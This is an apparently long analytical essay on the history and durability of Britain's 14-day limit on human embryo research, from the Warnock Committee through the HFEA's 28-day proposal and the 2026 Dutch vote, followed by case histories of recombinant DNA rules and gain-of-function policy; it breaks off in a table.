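The committee spent its entire twelfth meeting, on 9 November 1983, on embryo research. The first main item was a one-page count of the letters received so far. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 objected to experiments on embryos. Letter-writers select themselves, so the count was a poor measure of public opinion, but it made clear to members how strongly the opponents felt.

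The officials who served the committee had prepared 11 questions, including whether research should stop at five or six days, at 11 or 12 days, or at 14 days. They did not include the question of when life begins, because members had already agreed that this was a matter of belief as much as science. The officials also warned that many of the proposed limits reflected how long an embryo could survive in the laboratory. They called such limits "somewhat arbitrary", because a technical breakthrough could remove the reason for them.

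Another of the officials' papers offered a different kind of reason. Most cells in a very early embryo form the placenta and the membranes around the fetus. Only a small group, in a plate of cells called the embryonic disc, forms what they called the "embryo proper". They illustrated this with a twelve-stage diagram that ended in enlarged views of the disc. A member who accepted the distinction could see an embryo without a disc as different in kind from a later one, not just younger.

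Jenny Croft, the committee's joint secretary, had expected trouble at the meeting but found it their most constructive so far. She told the Home Office that the members had not yet settled on a limit, but that it would probably be much earlier than the 20 days its chief inspector had suggested. They decided on 14 days at their next meeting, on 8 December. According to the minutes, some members proposed it because they believed that scientists widely regarded it as reasonable. By day 14, an embryo in the womb would also have finished implanting, and the primitive streak would just have begun to form.

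The primitive streak is a heap of cells that appears at one end of the embryonic disc on about the fourteenth or fifteenth day. It is the first recognisable feature of the embryo proper. Occasionally two streaks form in one disc and produce identical twins, which cannot arise after this stage. So before the streak appears, nobody can tell whether an embryo will become one individual, two or none. McLaren thought that if she had to choose a stage and say "This is when I began being me", she would choose the appearance of the streak, as Cavaliere (2017) recounts in *A 14-day limit for bioethics*.

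Cavaliere credits McLaren with proposing the streak as the marker, which is probably right, but the surviving papers do not prove it. McLaren wrote a discussion paper, "Where to Draw the Line?", that nobody has found. Croft said it contained most of the substance on defining the limit. Franklin infers that it was the basis for the officials' account of embryonic development and for the committee's whole strategy, partly because McLaren published a similar argument under the same title in 1984. But the handwriting on the diagram is not McLaren's, and the December minutes attribute the 14-day proposal only to "some members". Warnock remembered McLaren giving a talk a year earlier, but the minutes of that meeting do not mention it.

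The streak gave the members a reason for stopping at about two weeks, but they did not want to rely on it alone. In a 2008 interview with Franklin and a colleague, Warnock explained that "it was no good having a developmental point". Another scientist might announce a more important one, or a researcher might claim that a particular embryo was developing late. Anyone could count days on a calendar. The day count was a proxy for the streak, which itself stood for a moral idea, the beginning of an individual. Most authorities said the streak appears at about 15 days, and the committee deliberately chose an earlier date. Time that an embryo spent frozen did not count toward the limit.

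### What people could accept in law

Warnock's own views would have led to a different rule. In October 1983 Croft told colleagues that Warnock personally "can find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage". But Warnock also recognised that public feeling required some control and probably a cut-off point.

In its published report, the Warnock Committee argued that any answer to the question of when life or personhood begins mixes facts with moral judgements, even though the question looks factual. The members therefore went straight to the question of how it is right to treat an embryo. They did not think a calculation of benefits could settle it, because people may find a practice unacceptable however useful it is. They also saw that no set of principles would satisfy everyone in a society where people hold many religions or none. But they concluded from the evidence that people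 shared a wish for "some barriers that are not to be crossed".

The law could set a minimum that most people could live with, and anyone who wanted stricter rules could follow them. Warnock later described the aim as an outcome "if not right then at least all right" to the largest number of people. The committee agreed that the embryo should have a special status and some protection in law. The majority thought research could override this protection if it had a serious purpose and no substitute.

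The 14-day limit was one part of the scheme the committee proposed. Every research project would need a licence from a new statutory authority with a lay chair and its own inspectors. Applicants would have to explain why they could not use animals or other material, how many embryos they needed and how they would dispose of them. Nobody could transfer an embryo to a woman after using it for research. Unlicensed work, or any work past the limit, would be a crime. The committee called the licensing body by far its most urgent recommendation, because none of the others could have any practical effect without it.

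Seven of the sixteen members dissented on embryo research. Three of them, the social workers Madeline Carriline and Jean Walker and the neurologist John Marshall, opposed all experiments. They thought it wrong to create something that could become a person and then destroy it. They also expected that if research were permitted, doctors would collect more eggs than their patients needed, so that calling the extra embryos "spare" would be a euphemism. They expected researchers to press for a later limit too, as some people already were.

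The other four dissenters accepted research on spare embryos but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee approved that by only nine to seven. But none of the dissenters proposed a different number of days. The committee agreed more on the need for enforcement than on what the law should allow. Even the three who wanted a complete ban asked for a licensing body and criminal penalties to control the handling of embryos in fertility treatment.

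### Six years from report to statute

At first the report seemed to have failed. The House of Lords debated it in October 1984, and opponents of research soon tried to settle the matter before the government could act. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who now sat as an Ulster Unionist, introduced a bill to prevent any experimental use of IVF embryos. In February 1985 MPs supported it by 238 votes to 66, but it never became law because the bill's opponents used up the available parliamentary time.

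In response to the threat, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It had no legal powers, but it inspected clinics and approved research projects, which let researchers show that they could work under supervision. Supporters of research also founded a campaign called Progress to lobby Parliament and the press, and Warnock and McLaren spent much of the period lobbying too.

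Part of the argument was about terminology. Supporters called an embryo in its first two weeks a "pre-embryo", a term that Cavaliere says came into use to justify the 14-day limit. Opponents attacked the distinction because it seemed to settle the moral question by renaming the embryo.

Supporters of embryo research also changed their argument. According to the sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose history Hammond-Browning follows, they said little about inherited disease in the early debates but later often made it their main subject. Hammond-Browning attributes the reversal in Parliament to the scientists' united front and to growing divisions among religious groups.

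The government put alternative clauses in its bill, one to forbid embryo research and one to allow it under licence, and gave members a free vote. In February 1990 the Lords chose to allow it by 234 votes to 80, and in April the Commons did the same by 364 to 193. Comparing the Commons vote with the 1985 vote on Powell's bill gives only a rough measure of how opinion changed, because just 304 MPs voted in 1985 and there was a general election in between. Still, the proposed limit was 14 days in both years, so a clear limit was not enough to persuade Parliament in 1985, and something else must explain much of the later support.

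Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, no licence may allow anyone to keep or use an embryo after the primitive streak appears. The Act treats the streak as having appeared by the end of 14 days, whatever the embryo looks like, so research must stop by then even if no streak is visible. Breaking this limit carries a maximum penalty of ten years in prison. The Act also created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began to license and inspect clinics and laboratories in 1991.

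### The same number without a statute

The United States had proposed the same limit five years before Britain but never set up a system to apply it. The government let the Ethics Advisory Board lapse in 1980, but federal rules still required the board's advice, so IVF research could not get federal money. The biologist Clifford Grobstein complained in The Scientist that the policy was ambiguous and even confused. An Institute of Medicine study later grew out of concern that, with federal support for human embryo research in effect barred, clinics were reaching the limits of the science behind IVF.

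Federal law did not forbid privately funded scientists to grow an embryo past 14 days, and it still does not, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies* (Matthews, Iltis and colleagues, 2021). American policy was therefore stricter than British policy on publicly funded research and much looser on privately funded research. *Federal ethics council releases report on ART* records that a later federal ethics council again asked for a prohibition, with the limit set between 10 and 14 days.

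Matthews and colleagues add that scientists appear to have respected the limit whether or not their country's law required it. This is weak evidence that a widely known numerical limit can restrain people without a statute, because for most of the period nobody had the means to exceed it.

### Objections to the limit

Critics on both sides called the number arbitrary, arguing that an embryo's moral character does not change between the thirteenth day and the fifteenth. Some supporters of research wanted to continue for as long as the technology allowed, while opponents wanted a complete ban. The philosopher John Harris, who supported research, objected to relying on the primitive streak. He argued that if an embryo matters because it could become a person, it matters just as much before the streak appears, since the streak only shows how many people it might become.

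Matthews and colleagues reply that the committee had specific reasons for choosing the number. The streak is easy to see, it marks the first major organisation of the embryo, and twinning does not seem to occur after it. These are good reasons for a limit at around two weeks, but they do not show that 14 days is better than 13, and they do not answer Harris's objection. Cavaliere replies more convincingly that the critics misunderstood the committee's job. The government had asked for rules that would keep public trust, and a compromise could do that without a consistent theory of the embryo. Warnock made a similar point in 2008, recalling that "the essential thing was to have a line" and that the committee never claimed an embryo was completely different after 14 days.

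The committee's handling of its evidence is harder to defend. The government never published the submissions, and the committee did not explain how much weight it gave any of them. Hammond-Browning read the organisations' submissions in the House of Commons Library in 2005. When she returned in 2014, most were missing, and she never located the letters from the public. She presumes from comments in the report and Warnock's later statements that the members considered everything. She also found that the report's summary of the arguments matches the submissions. But only one submission, from the Council of Reform and Liberal Rabbis, clearly set out the view that the majority in effect adopted, that an embryo's value grows as it develops.

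The files Franklin found fill part of the gap. They show that members saw the count of hostile letters before they discussed the limit, and that public feeling helped persuade Warnock that some cut-off was necessary. They do not show that the consultation produced the 14-day figure. Matthews and colleagues suggest that the limit may owe much of its longevity to a "deliberative and transparent process". The British process was deliberative but only partly transparent. The committee published its reasoning and disagreements, but its papers stayed closed for more than thirty years.

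The most damaging objection is that the limit barely restricted scientists' work when they accepted it. In 1984 they could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for only five or six days. Matthews and colleagues point out that supporters of research therefore gave up little, while people who wanted a complete ban gave up their main demand. Researchers did not report growing embryos for 12 or 13 days until 2016.

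The committee's officials had foreseen that technology would overtake any limit based on what was then possible, and the members chose a limit with a different justification. Croft recalled that they did not want to be left without a defence when "some clever person" kept an embryo alive for 21 days. The licensing rules also imposed real burdens from the start. The committee's defenders can cite all this in partial reply, but these facts do not show that scientists would have accepted the limit if it had stopped work they were already doing.

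### The claims of later admirers

The limit's reputation goes well beyond what the committee's records support. In *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, Cave calls the report a pioneering model that has stood the test of time. In *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, Franklin and Jackson (2024) write that a lasting public acceptance, which they call the "Warnock Consensus", allowed Parliament to approve stem cell research and mitochondrial donation. Franklin said in an interview with Christ's College, Cambridge, that the rule had helped increase public confidence in such research.

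The records show a committee with very different members agreeing on a limit that everyone could understand. They also show hostile letters, seven dissenters and, soon afterwards, a heavy defeat in the Commons, so any consensus came later. The limit may have helped to create that consensus, as may the HFEA's inspections, six years of public argument, or the growing number of families with children born through IVF. Most of these came within a few years of each other, so their effects are very hard to separate. The American case shows only that proposing a 14-day limit was not enough.

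Franklin admires the settlement but considers the appeal to biology its weakest part. In her view, the real basis for the limit was social, because people wanted the benefits of research but would accept it only within a clear and enforceable boundary. The committee presented the boundary as partly a fact about embryos, which made it easier to defend in 1984 but also let later scientists argue that the facts had changed.

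## Case history: the 14-day limit under pressure since 1990

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research has stayed the same since 1990, although Parliament has changed much of the law around it. The limit only began to restrict scientists in 2016, so the last ten years are a better test of its durability than the first 26.

### More purposes, same number

The 1990 Act restricted the reasons for embryo research as well as its length. The HFEA could license a project only if it served one of five purposes, which concerned infertility, congenital disease, miscarriage, contraception and the detection of genetic faults in embryos. Ministers could add purposes quickly by regulation, which each House can approve or reject but not amend. The 14-day limit is in the Act itself, so changing it would normally take another Act.

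The five purposes soon became too narrow for what scientists wanted to do. In 1998 a team at the University of Wisconsin obtained stem cells from human embryos. These cells can develop into almost any tissue, and researchers hoped to use them against diseases unrelated to reproduction, such as Parkinson's. MPs later voted 366 to 174 for regulations that added research into serious disease and the general study of embryo development to the list. The regulations took effect in January 2001.

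In 2008 Parliament also allowed licensed research on embryos that combine human and animal material, and applied the same 14-day limit to them. HFEA's *Modernising fertility law* (2023) describes the 2008 changes as the only update to the Act itself. The changes made possible later regulations on mitochondrial donation, in which doctors use part of another woman's egg so that a mother does not pass on certain inherited diseases. Parliament approved the procedure in 2015.

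Members may have accepted new kinds of research in these votes because the limit reassured them. But the limit may also have gone unchanged because no scientist could have used a fifteenth day in 2001 or 2008, and because the purposes were much easier to amend than the limit. The votes are equally consistent with both explanations.

### The 2016 experiments

In May 2016 two teams reported growing human embryos for 12 or 13 days. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz led one at the University of Cambridge, and Ali Brivanlou led the other at Rockefeller University. Earlier cultures had rarely lasted much beyond a week, because that is when an embryo normally implants in the uterus.

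The teams thawed embryos that IVF patients had donated, removed the outer shell and put them in dishes with a liquid that Zernicka-Goetz's laboratory had developed for mouse embryos. The embryos attached to the bottom of the dish. Over the following days, the cells that would form the body separated from those that would form the supporting tissues, and cavities opened between them. Biologists had not known that a human embryo could do this without contact with its mother's tissue. Many embryos died during the experiments, and the survivors were flatter than embryos in the womb. Both teams ended their experiments to respect the 14-day limit.

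Until then, scientists gave up nothing by obeying the limit. Laboratories now destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it and no longer because the technique fails, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British body. The experiments did not show how much longer a human embryo could last in a dish. But in 2019 two teams in China grew monkey embryos to about 20 days, and the HFEA considers it "increasingly possible" to sustain human embryos past 14 days.

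Scientists want the extra days because they know very little about what happens during them. At two weeks many women do not yet know they are pregnant, and tissue from terminated pregnancies generally becomes available only from about the fourth week. Some miscarriages and congenital diseases may begin in this period.

The limit may also discourage research that it permits. Sarah Norcross, director of the Progress Educational Trust (PET), argued that projects which only approach 14 days have more difficulty getting permission and funding. PET, which grew out of the Progress campaign of the 1980s, supports extending the limit, so it has an interest in making this argument. Her claim is still plausible, because a funder could hesitate over a project whose most interesting result might come on day 15.

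The New York team's decision to stop is better evidence of voluntary restraint than anything before 2016. No federal law required it, and the team might have been able to go further. But this was a single laboratory with practical reasons to comply. International guidelines then forbade longer cultures, and the team could have had trouble publishing its results if it had ignored them.

### A guideline without a number

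Those guidelines came from the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional association. They have no legal force, but universities, funders and journals use them to decide what work to support. The 2016 edition prohibited culturing human embryos past 14 days or past the appearance of the primitive streak.

In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research removed the culture of human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited research, without setting a new maximum. It asked scientific academies, funders and regulators to lead public discussions about allowing longer cultures. Where a country's law allowed them and the public broadly supported them, a specialised committee could decide whether a project's aims justified the extra time. Researchers would have to use as few embryos as possible.

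The ISSCR replaced a bright-line rule with a standard. This did not change what British scientists could lawfully do, but it mattered much more for privately funded research in the United States, where the guidelines had been one of the few restraints. The new wording is also hard for an outsider to apply because it gives no test of "broad public support". Two committees could reach opposite conclusions from the same opinion poll. An update in 2025 dealt with embryo models made from stem cells and did not restore a day limit for embryos.

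### The HFEA's 28 days

British institutions took longer to respond. The Nuffield Council held a workshop in December 2016 and published a background paper and 12 personal reflections by participants, but it made no recommendations, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. In its 2023 proposals for law reform, the HFEA asked for more freedom to accommodate new science, but its board did not agree to recommend a longer limit until November 2024.

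The HFEA recommended a maximum of 28 days and proposed to consider applications case by case, as PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reported. Researchers would have to grow embryos for the shortest time that would answer their question, so a project that needed 17 days would be limited to 17, according to Focus on Reproduction's *Reform needed on laws around human embryo research and donation, say experts*. The HFEA expected research in the third and fourth weeks to help explain early pregnancy problems and congenital disease, and perhaps lead to treatments. It also wanted Britain to remain a good place for this kind of science.

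In *HFEA Chief Executive Peter Thompson on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson recalls two objections that the board weighed. Some people oppose all embryo research and therefore any extension. Others accept the present limit but want scientists to learn more from the first 14 days before asking for another 14. The board acknowledged both views and decided "on balance" in favour of extension. Laboratories have been able to study the second week for only about a decade, which strengthens the second objection.

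Supporters of a 28-day limit can point to a biological marker, as supporters of 14 days could. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, finishes closing at around 28 days. Briefly's *Human embryo research*, a summary of the case for the change, treats this as a visible cut-off like the primitive streak. But the neural tube matters morally because of its connection with sensation, whereas the streak stood for the beginning of an individual. A 28-day limit would also be later than any of the main stopping points put to the Warnock committee, even the one meant to rule out pain.

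To make the change, Parliament would have to replace the number and also remove the Act's wording on the primitive streak, and so give up the biological reason for the old limit.

It has not begun to do so. The King's Speech of May 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, did not mention fertility law. The minutes in HFEA's *Authority meeting* (2026) record that the HFEA's chair called this disappointing. According to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates, a government spokeswoman, Baroness Blake, told the House of Lords on 4 June that there was no time to reform the Act in the current session, although ministers were considering options. The HFEA may have lowered its expectations. In its briefing for that debate, *House of Lords debate* (2026), it asked for powers to regulate online clinics and to impose fines, but left out the 14-day limit.

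This makes the limit's survival harder to interpret. A limit may last because people still support it or because nobody has found time to change it, and since 2024 lack of time has probably mattered more. Politicians also have reasons to avoid the subject. Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA who wants reform, acknowledged that legislators might "pile in" with other restrictions once a bill was open.

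Deech suggested letting ministers extend the limit through a statutory instrument, the kind of procedure Parliament used to add research purposes in 2001. This would solve the problem of parliamentary time but also make later extensions easier. The American limit on supercomputer exports, which officials could change without a new law, rose six times in six years.

The Nuffield Council's review was meant to inform the government's decision. The council first planned to publish its conclusions in summer 2026, then moved the date to autumn, but had apparently not released the final report by 5 December. Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Reviewing the 14-day rule* says that the project will map the options, and its public dialogue considered the consequences of maintaining, amending or removing the limit. Early in December, the council's *Public dialogue* presented three possible approaches through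 nine fictional audio stories and recommended none of them. The council has said that it does not aim to advocate a particular outcome, so its report may not settle the matter for ministers.

### Embryos made without fertilisation

A stem cell-based embryo model is a cluster of cells, made from stem cells rather than by combining an egg and a sperm, that organises itself into something like an early embryo. In 2023 a team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported a model that resembled a 14-day embryo in many respects. Such models could help scientists study miscarriage and test whether medicines are safe in pregnancy, without destroying embryos.

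They also fall outside British embryo law. This is the second time a new technique has exposed a gap in the law's definition of an embryo. The 1990 Act described an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", which covered every embryo laboratories could then make. Cloning, in which a scientist puts the nucleus of a body cell into an egg, involves no fertilisation. In November 2001 the High Court accepted an anti-abortion group's argument that the Act therefore did not cover cloned embryos. Within three weeks Parliament passed an emergency law against placing one in a woman.

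Higher courts later reversed the ruling. In 2003 the House of Lords held that Parliament had meant to protect all live human embryos outside the body, however scientists created them. The judges repaired an outdated definition by looking at its purpose, but this took more than a year, during which the law was uncertain. In 2008 Parliament widened the definition to include an egg undergoing any process capable of producing an embryo, but embryo models do not start from an egg.

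Extending the definition again would not be enough, because a limit counted in days does not suit these models. The Weizmann models reached the equivalent of day 14 after about eight days of growth, since they began from cells that had already passed the earliest stages. Under the ordinary limit, scientists could grow a model well beyond the stage at which they must destroy an embryo. The primitive streak would be a better measure, but a model could lack a streak and still have other features that people care about. Experts have not agreed which ones matter. In September 2026, *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduced a new ethical framework from Naomi Moris and colleagues.

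The Nuffield Council opposes treating the models as embryos in law. It considers this disproportionate and points to Australia, where a similar interpretation has effectively halted the research. The British definition is underinclusive, and the Australian one may be overinclusive. The council recommends that Parliament state that models and embryos are legally distinct, ban implanting a model in a human or animal for reproduction, and set up a regulatory sandbox, where a regulator would test rules on real projects.

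For now, British researchers have a voluntary code that PET and Cambridge Reproduction, a university research network, published in 2024. The ISSCR's 2025 update requires every three-dimensional model to have a scientific justification, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight. It also forbids transferring a model to a uterus or growing one towards viability in the laboratory. Both the code and the update set fixed prohibitions on outcomes that almost everyone rejects and let reviewers decide how long each experiment can run.

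New techniques can also weaken a ban whose wording stays the same. Since 1996 the US Congress has forbidden federal funding for research that destroys human embryos. After the discovery of embryonic stem cells, government lawyers concluded that federal money could pay for work on the cells as long as someone else had paid to destroy the embryo. The psychiatrist Aaron Kheriaty, in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, calls this interpretation "creative". Congress has renewed the ban every year, but it has restricted much less than its supporters intended.

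### The Dutch vote

On 10 November 2026 the Dutch Senate voted by 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, while leaving the 14-day limit unchanged. The lower house had approved the bill in December 2025 by 90 votes to 59. Dutch researchers could previously use only embryos left over from IVF, which are already too developed to show what happens in the first hours after fertilisation (Infobae, *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos*, 2026).

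The new law allows researchers to create embryos to study infertility, assisted reproduction, hereditary or congenital disease and transplant medicine, according to f-news' *Niederlande*. Nobody may implant these embryos, and reproductive cloning and heritable genetic changes remain illegal. A central committee must find each project "justified and proportionate", according to Aleteia's *Les Pays-Bas autorisent la création d'embryons humains pour la recherche* (2026). A royal decree will set the date the law takes effect.

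Britain has allowed scientists to create embryos for research since 1990, so the Netherlands reached the same combination of rules 36 years later. The Dutch case also suggests that the 14-day limit is firmly established. In 2023 the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the government, recommended raising the limit to 28 days. The bill's sponsors kept it at 14, although they were willing to seek another change that many legislators found morally repugnant.

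The ban they removed was supposed to be temporary. The bill's official text, the Eerste Kamer's *Gewijzigd voorstel van wet* (2025), uses that word, but the ban dates from the Embryo Act of 2002 and lasted more than two decades. A restriction can outlive its expected term if nobody can assemble the majority needed to remove it.

Dutch law forbids research on specially created embryos when another method is available. The Rathenau Institute, which studies the social effects of technology, warned that lifting the ban could weaken the search for such methods. Three opponents in the lower house, Krul, Bikker and Van Dijk (2025), cited this warning in a motion that asked the government to keep funding the search and report on it every year. The concern applies to prohibitions in general, since lifting one removes some of researchers' reason to look for substitutes.

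### What should happen to the limit

People who want a new fixed limit accept the Warnock committee's method but think its number is out of date. A commentary published by PET argues that a 28-day rule now makes both scientific and ethical sense. Anyone could still state the limit, and an inspector could still check it. The proposal's weakness is that the main new fact since 1990 is scientists' ability to culture embryos for longer. If that ability is enough reason to move the limit now, it will be enough reason to move it again when somebody can reach day 40.

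Others would rely on case review, which is close to the ISSCR's position. A committee could allow 16 days for a valuable project and refuse 10 for a trivial one, which no fixed number can do. But the public would have to trust the committee, whose expert members would probably come from the same field as the applicants. The HFEA's proposal combines case review with a fixed ceiling, which would still apply if the reviewers became too generous.

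The case for keeping the 14-day limit depends more on scientists keeping their promises than on the embryos themselves. Scientists gained permission for their research partly by accepting a limit, and if they ask to change it as soon as it gets in their way, the public may doubt the next limit they accept. The Nuffield Council warns that public trust could also suffer if the law falls so far behind the science that regulators can only react to events. Neither side has much direct evidence, because no country yet has a long record of how public trust responds to a longer limit.

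For people who reject embryo research altogether, the number of days is secondary. According to Blaze Media's *The Netherlands may soon create human beings* (2026), Cardinal Wim Eijk, the Archbishop of Utrecht, argued that an embryo's value is essential and the value of research is only instrumental, so the two cannot be weighed against each other. Hilde Wendel, one of the Dutch bill's sponsors, held that some interests can outweigh an embryo's claim to protection. No limit on the number of days can reconcile these two positions. Kheriaty also makes the practical argument that public money should go to other kinds of stem cell research, which he says have already produced effective treatments.

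### Testing the slippery slope

A slippery-slope argument is a claim that one permission, even if harmless in itself, will lead to others that its supporters would now reject. Three of the Warnock dissenters expected researchers to press for a later limit. In the Dutch debate, the Christian Union party warned that the new law would prepare the way for heritable genetic changes and cloning. Warnock herself took the danger seriously, and argued in 2017 that only a fixed limit could prevent it.

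| Possible next step | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More purposes for research | Britain added them in 2001 |
| Embryos with human and animal material | Legal for research in Britain since 2008 |
| Creating embryos for research | Legal in Britain since 1990; the Dutch parliament approved it in 2026 |
| Heritable changes in children | Britain has allowed mitochondrial donation since 2015, but not editing of an embryo's genes for reproduction |
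| Reproductive cloning | Illegal in both countries |
| Research past 14 days | Illegal in both countries; the HFEA recommended 28 days in 2024 |

The dissenters were right to expect pressure, and the range of permitted work has grown. But legislators approved the main extensions in open votes, often after years of argument, and they refused others. When a new cloning technique appeared, Britain tightened the law. This record counts against the claim that a society cannot stop once it has started. A weaker claim, that each permission makes the next more likely, is consistent with the record but hard to prove, because stem cells and better culture methods would have created demand for new research whatever Parliament had decided in 1990.

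The argument also has a logical form, which cannot be tested with the table: if a medical benefit justifies research on day 14, it should also justify research on day 15. Schelling saw this difficulty in any smooth scale, and the usual answer is a fixed number.

The 14-day limit's long history is weaker evidence than it seems that such limits hold once they start to restrict research. Two other restrictions on embryo research relied on a fixed date. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to stem cells that scientists had obtained by the ninth of that month, and President Obama removed the restriction in 2009. Germany, whose embryo law is among the strictest in Europe, decided in 2002 to allow imports only of stem cells that dated from before that year. In 2008 its parliament moved the cut-off to May 2007. Both dates were clear, but the older cells became less useful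 as better ones appeared, and within eight years one limit had been removed and the other loosened. The 14-day limit has now lasted ten years since it began to restrict scientists.

If Parliament moved to 28 days, the dissenters' prediction would have come true after more than 40 years. Another extension would depend partly on what scientists would gain from it. From about the fourth week they can study tissue from terminated pregnancies, so they would have less reason to ask for a fifth week than they now have to ask for a third.

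## Case histories: recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research and mirror life

Britain's embryo limit is set in days. Biologists and governments have also tried to limit research that has no such simple measure. In the 1970s they restricted recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Since 2014 the US government has tried to restrict gain-of-function research, which gives a microbe new or stronger abilities. Since 2024 scientists have asked for a limit on mirror life, which nobody can make yet. These organisms would be built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things.

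### The pause of 1974

The first limit on recombinant DNA research was a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. Eleven American scientists, including Berg and Baltimore, asked researchers to put off two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards and settled some of the open questions. They had no power to enforce this. Several of them had helped to invent the technique, so they were asking for a halt to work that they and their rivals could already do.

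The letter also asked for an international meeting, which gave the pause a likely end point. According to the *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, the meeting took place on 24–27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. About 140 people attended, mostly biologists, with some lawyers and physicians. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards matched to its estimated risk, and that a few experiments should wait.

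In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines. The NIH set four levels of physical containment, from P1 for the safest work to P4 for the most dangerous, and prohibited a few experiments altogether. Most projects could therefore go ahead under the required containment. If officials later thought an experiment was safer than they had feared, they could move it down a level without abandoning the system.

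The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, not a law. They now cover all relevant research at an institution that takes NIH money for such work, including projects funded by others, but a company that takes none can ignore them.

### The Cambridge review board

Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed a law on recombinant DNA research after Harvard's plan to build a special laboratory for the work alarmed many residents. The city council held two crowded hearings in the summer of 1976. At the second, on 7 July, it voted 5 to 4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council later extended the moratorium by three months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*.

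The council also created a review board. Some people wanted it to consist of supporters, opponents and a few neutral citizens, but the city manager rejected this in a letter of 6 August (City of Cambridge (1976)), fearing that it would create antagonism. The board could ask for laboratory plans, seek reports from officials and residents and, with the manager's approval, consult city staff.

Cambridge Day, a local news site, reports that none of the seven members had done biological research. They included a nun who worked as a hospital nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician. They met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would.

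The board unanimously recommended letting researchers work at the P3 level if they followed the NIH guidelines and some extra local restrictions. In February 1977 the council made these recommendations law (Dalton, *City Council Approves DNA Research*). A permanent citizens' committee then took over the monitoring, with advice from members of the old board (Dahl, 1977, *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*).

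The board won respect from both opponents and supporters of the research. George Wald, a Harvard biologist who opposed it, told The Harvard Crimson that the members had educated themselves well and "exercised sober judgement". Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported it, was also impressed. Accounts differ on the position of Alfred Vellucci, the mayor who had led the campaign against Harvard's plans. The Crimson reported that the council approved the recommendations over his objections, but Cambridge Day counts him among the law's supporters.

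This is good evidence that people without scientific training can reach a usable decision on a technical question if they have enough time, but weaker evidence that this panel reached the right one. Cambridge Day attributes the outcome to both the existing data and the supporters' more polished argument, and a lay panel may struggle to tell how much each influenced it. The members also had the NIH guidelines to build on. They decided whether expert rules were strict enough for their city, which is easier than writing rules from scratch.

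### How the rules loosened

The NIH was ready to relax its guidelines within eighteen months of issuing them. Its director, Donald Fredrickson, held an open meeting in December 1977 to discuss the changes, and The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported an overflow crowd. By then, specialists in infectious disease had concluded that the weakened bacteria most laboratories used were very unlikely to start an epidemic, and several years of experiments had produced no known outbreak. The NIH eased the rules in 1978 and several more times over the next few years, until much routine work was exempt.

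The lack of accidents did not show whether the rules had worked or had never been necessary. But the scientists had asked for a pause to allow time to study the hazards, and the rules loosened after that study was done. Researchers could also see in advance what kind of evidence would change the rules.

The guidelines are still in force but may soon be replaced. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement that would cover all biological hazards in medical research laboratories and reduce the rules for low-risk work. The current guidelines apply when a scientist uses a particular technique, which was always an imperfect proxy for danger because a natural virus can be far more harmful than most engineered bacteria. According to a summary by the NIH (2026), the draft would also require each institution to give the agency a written assurance of compliance and renew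 it every four years.

### What Asilomar left out

Critics have long argued that the scientists at Asilomar chose a question that suited them. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) gives the purpose as reviewing progress and finding ways to deal with "the potential biohazards of this work". This left out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people, both of which David Baltimore, an organiser, set aside when he opened the meeting. It also left out who would own and profit from the technology. Park and Thacher (1977) criticised experts' role in the whole debate in *Dealing With Experts*, an essay in a magazine for politically radical scientists.

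Leaving biological weapons off the Asilomar agenda was a serious omission, though the organisers had reasonable grounds for it. Biologists knew something about containing microbes but had no special authority over military policy. They also had only four days, and a wider agenda might have produced no agreement at all. But the Soviet Union was then secretly expanding a biological weapons programme that would use genetic engineering, and containment rules for civilian laboratories could do nothing to stop it.

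The question stayed narrow after the meeting. The Cambridge board did not need to satisfy scientists, but its job was to investigate health hazards, so it considered much the same issues. When a public body asks citizens to judge a limit, it has already influenced their answer by deciding what the limit is about.

### Why gain-of-function research is hard to define

In 2011 a dispute began over two NIH-funded projects that had made a bird flu virus able to spread through the air between mammals. Some scientists thought the work would help the world prepare for a pandemic. Others feared that an accident or a hostile reader of the published results might cause one. People began to call such work "gain-of-function research", although the term literally covers any genetic change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability, and most such changes pose no danger to anyone.

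The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), a briefing for US legislators, describes a dilemma in defining such research. A broad definition would disrupt harmless research in areas such as health and bioenergy, while a narrow one might have little effect. Scientists could also interpret either definition in a way that let them carry on.

A virologist may not know what a modified virus can do until the experiment is over, whereas an embryologist knows an embryo's age before deciding whether to continue. An experiment can make a virus more dangerous even when it has a different aim. Any rule meant to stop dangerous experiments in advance therefore has to rely on predictions of their results. The US government has tried five wordings for such a rule in twelve years.

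| Policy | Research covered | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2014 | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease | Paused federal funding |
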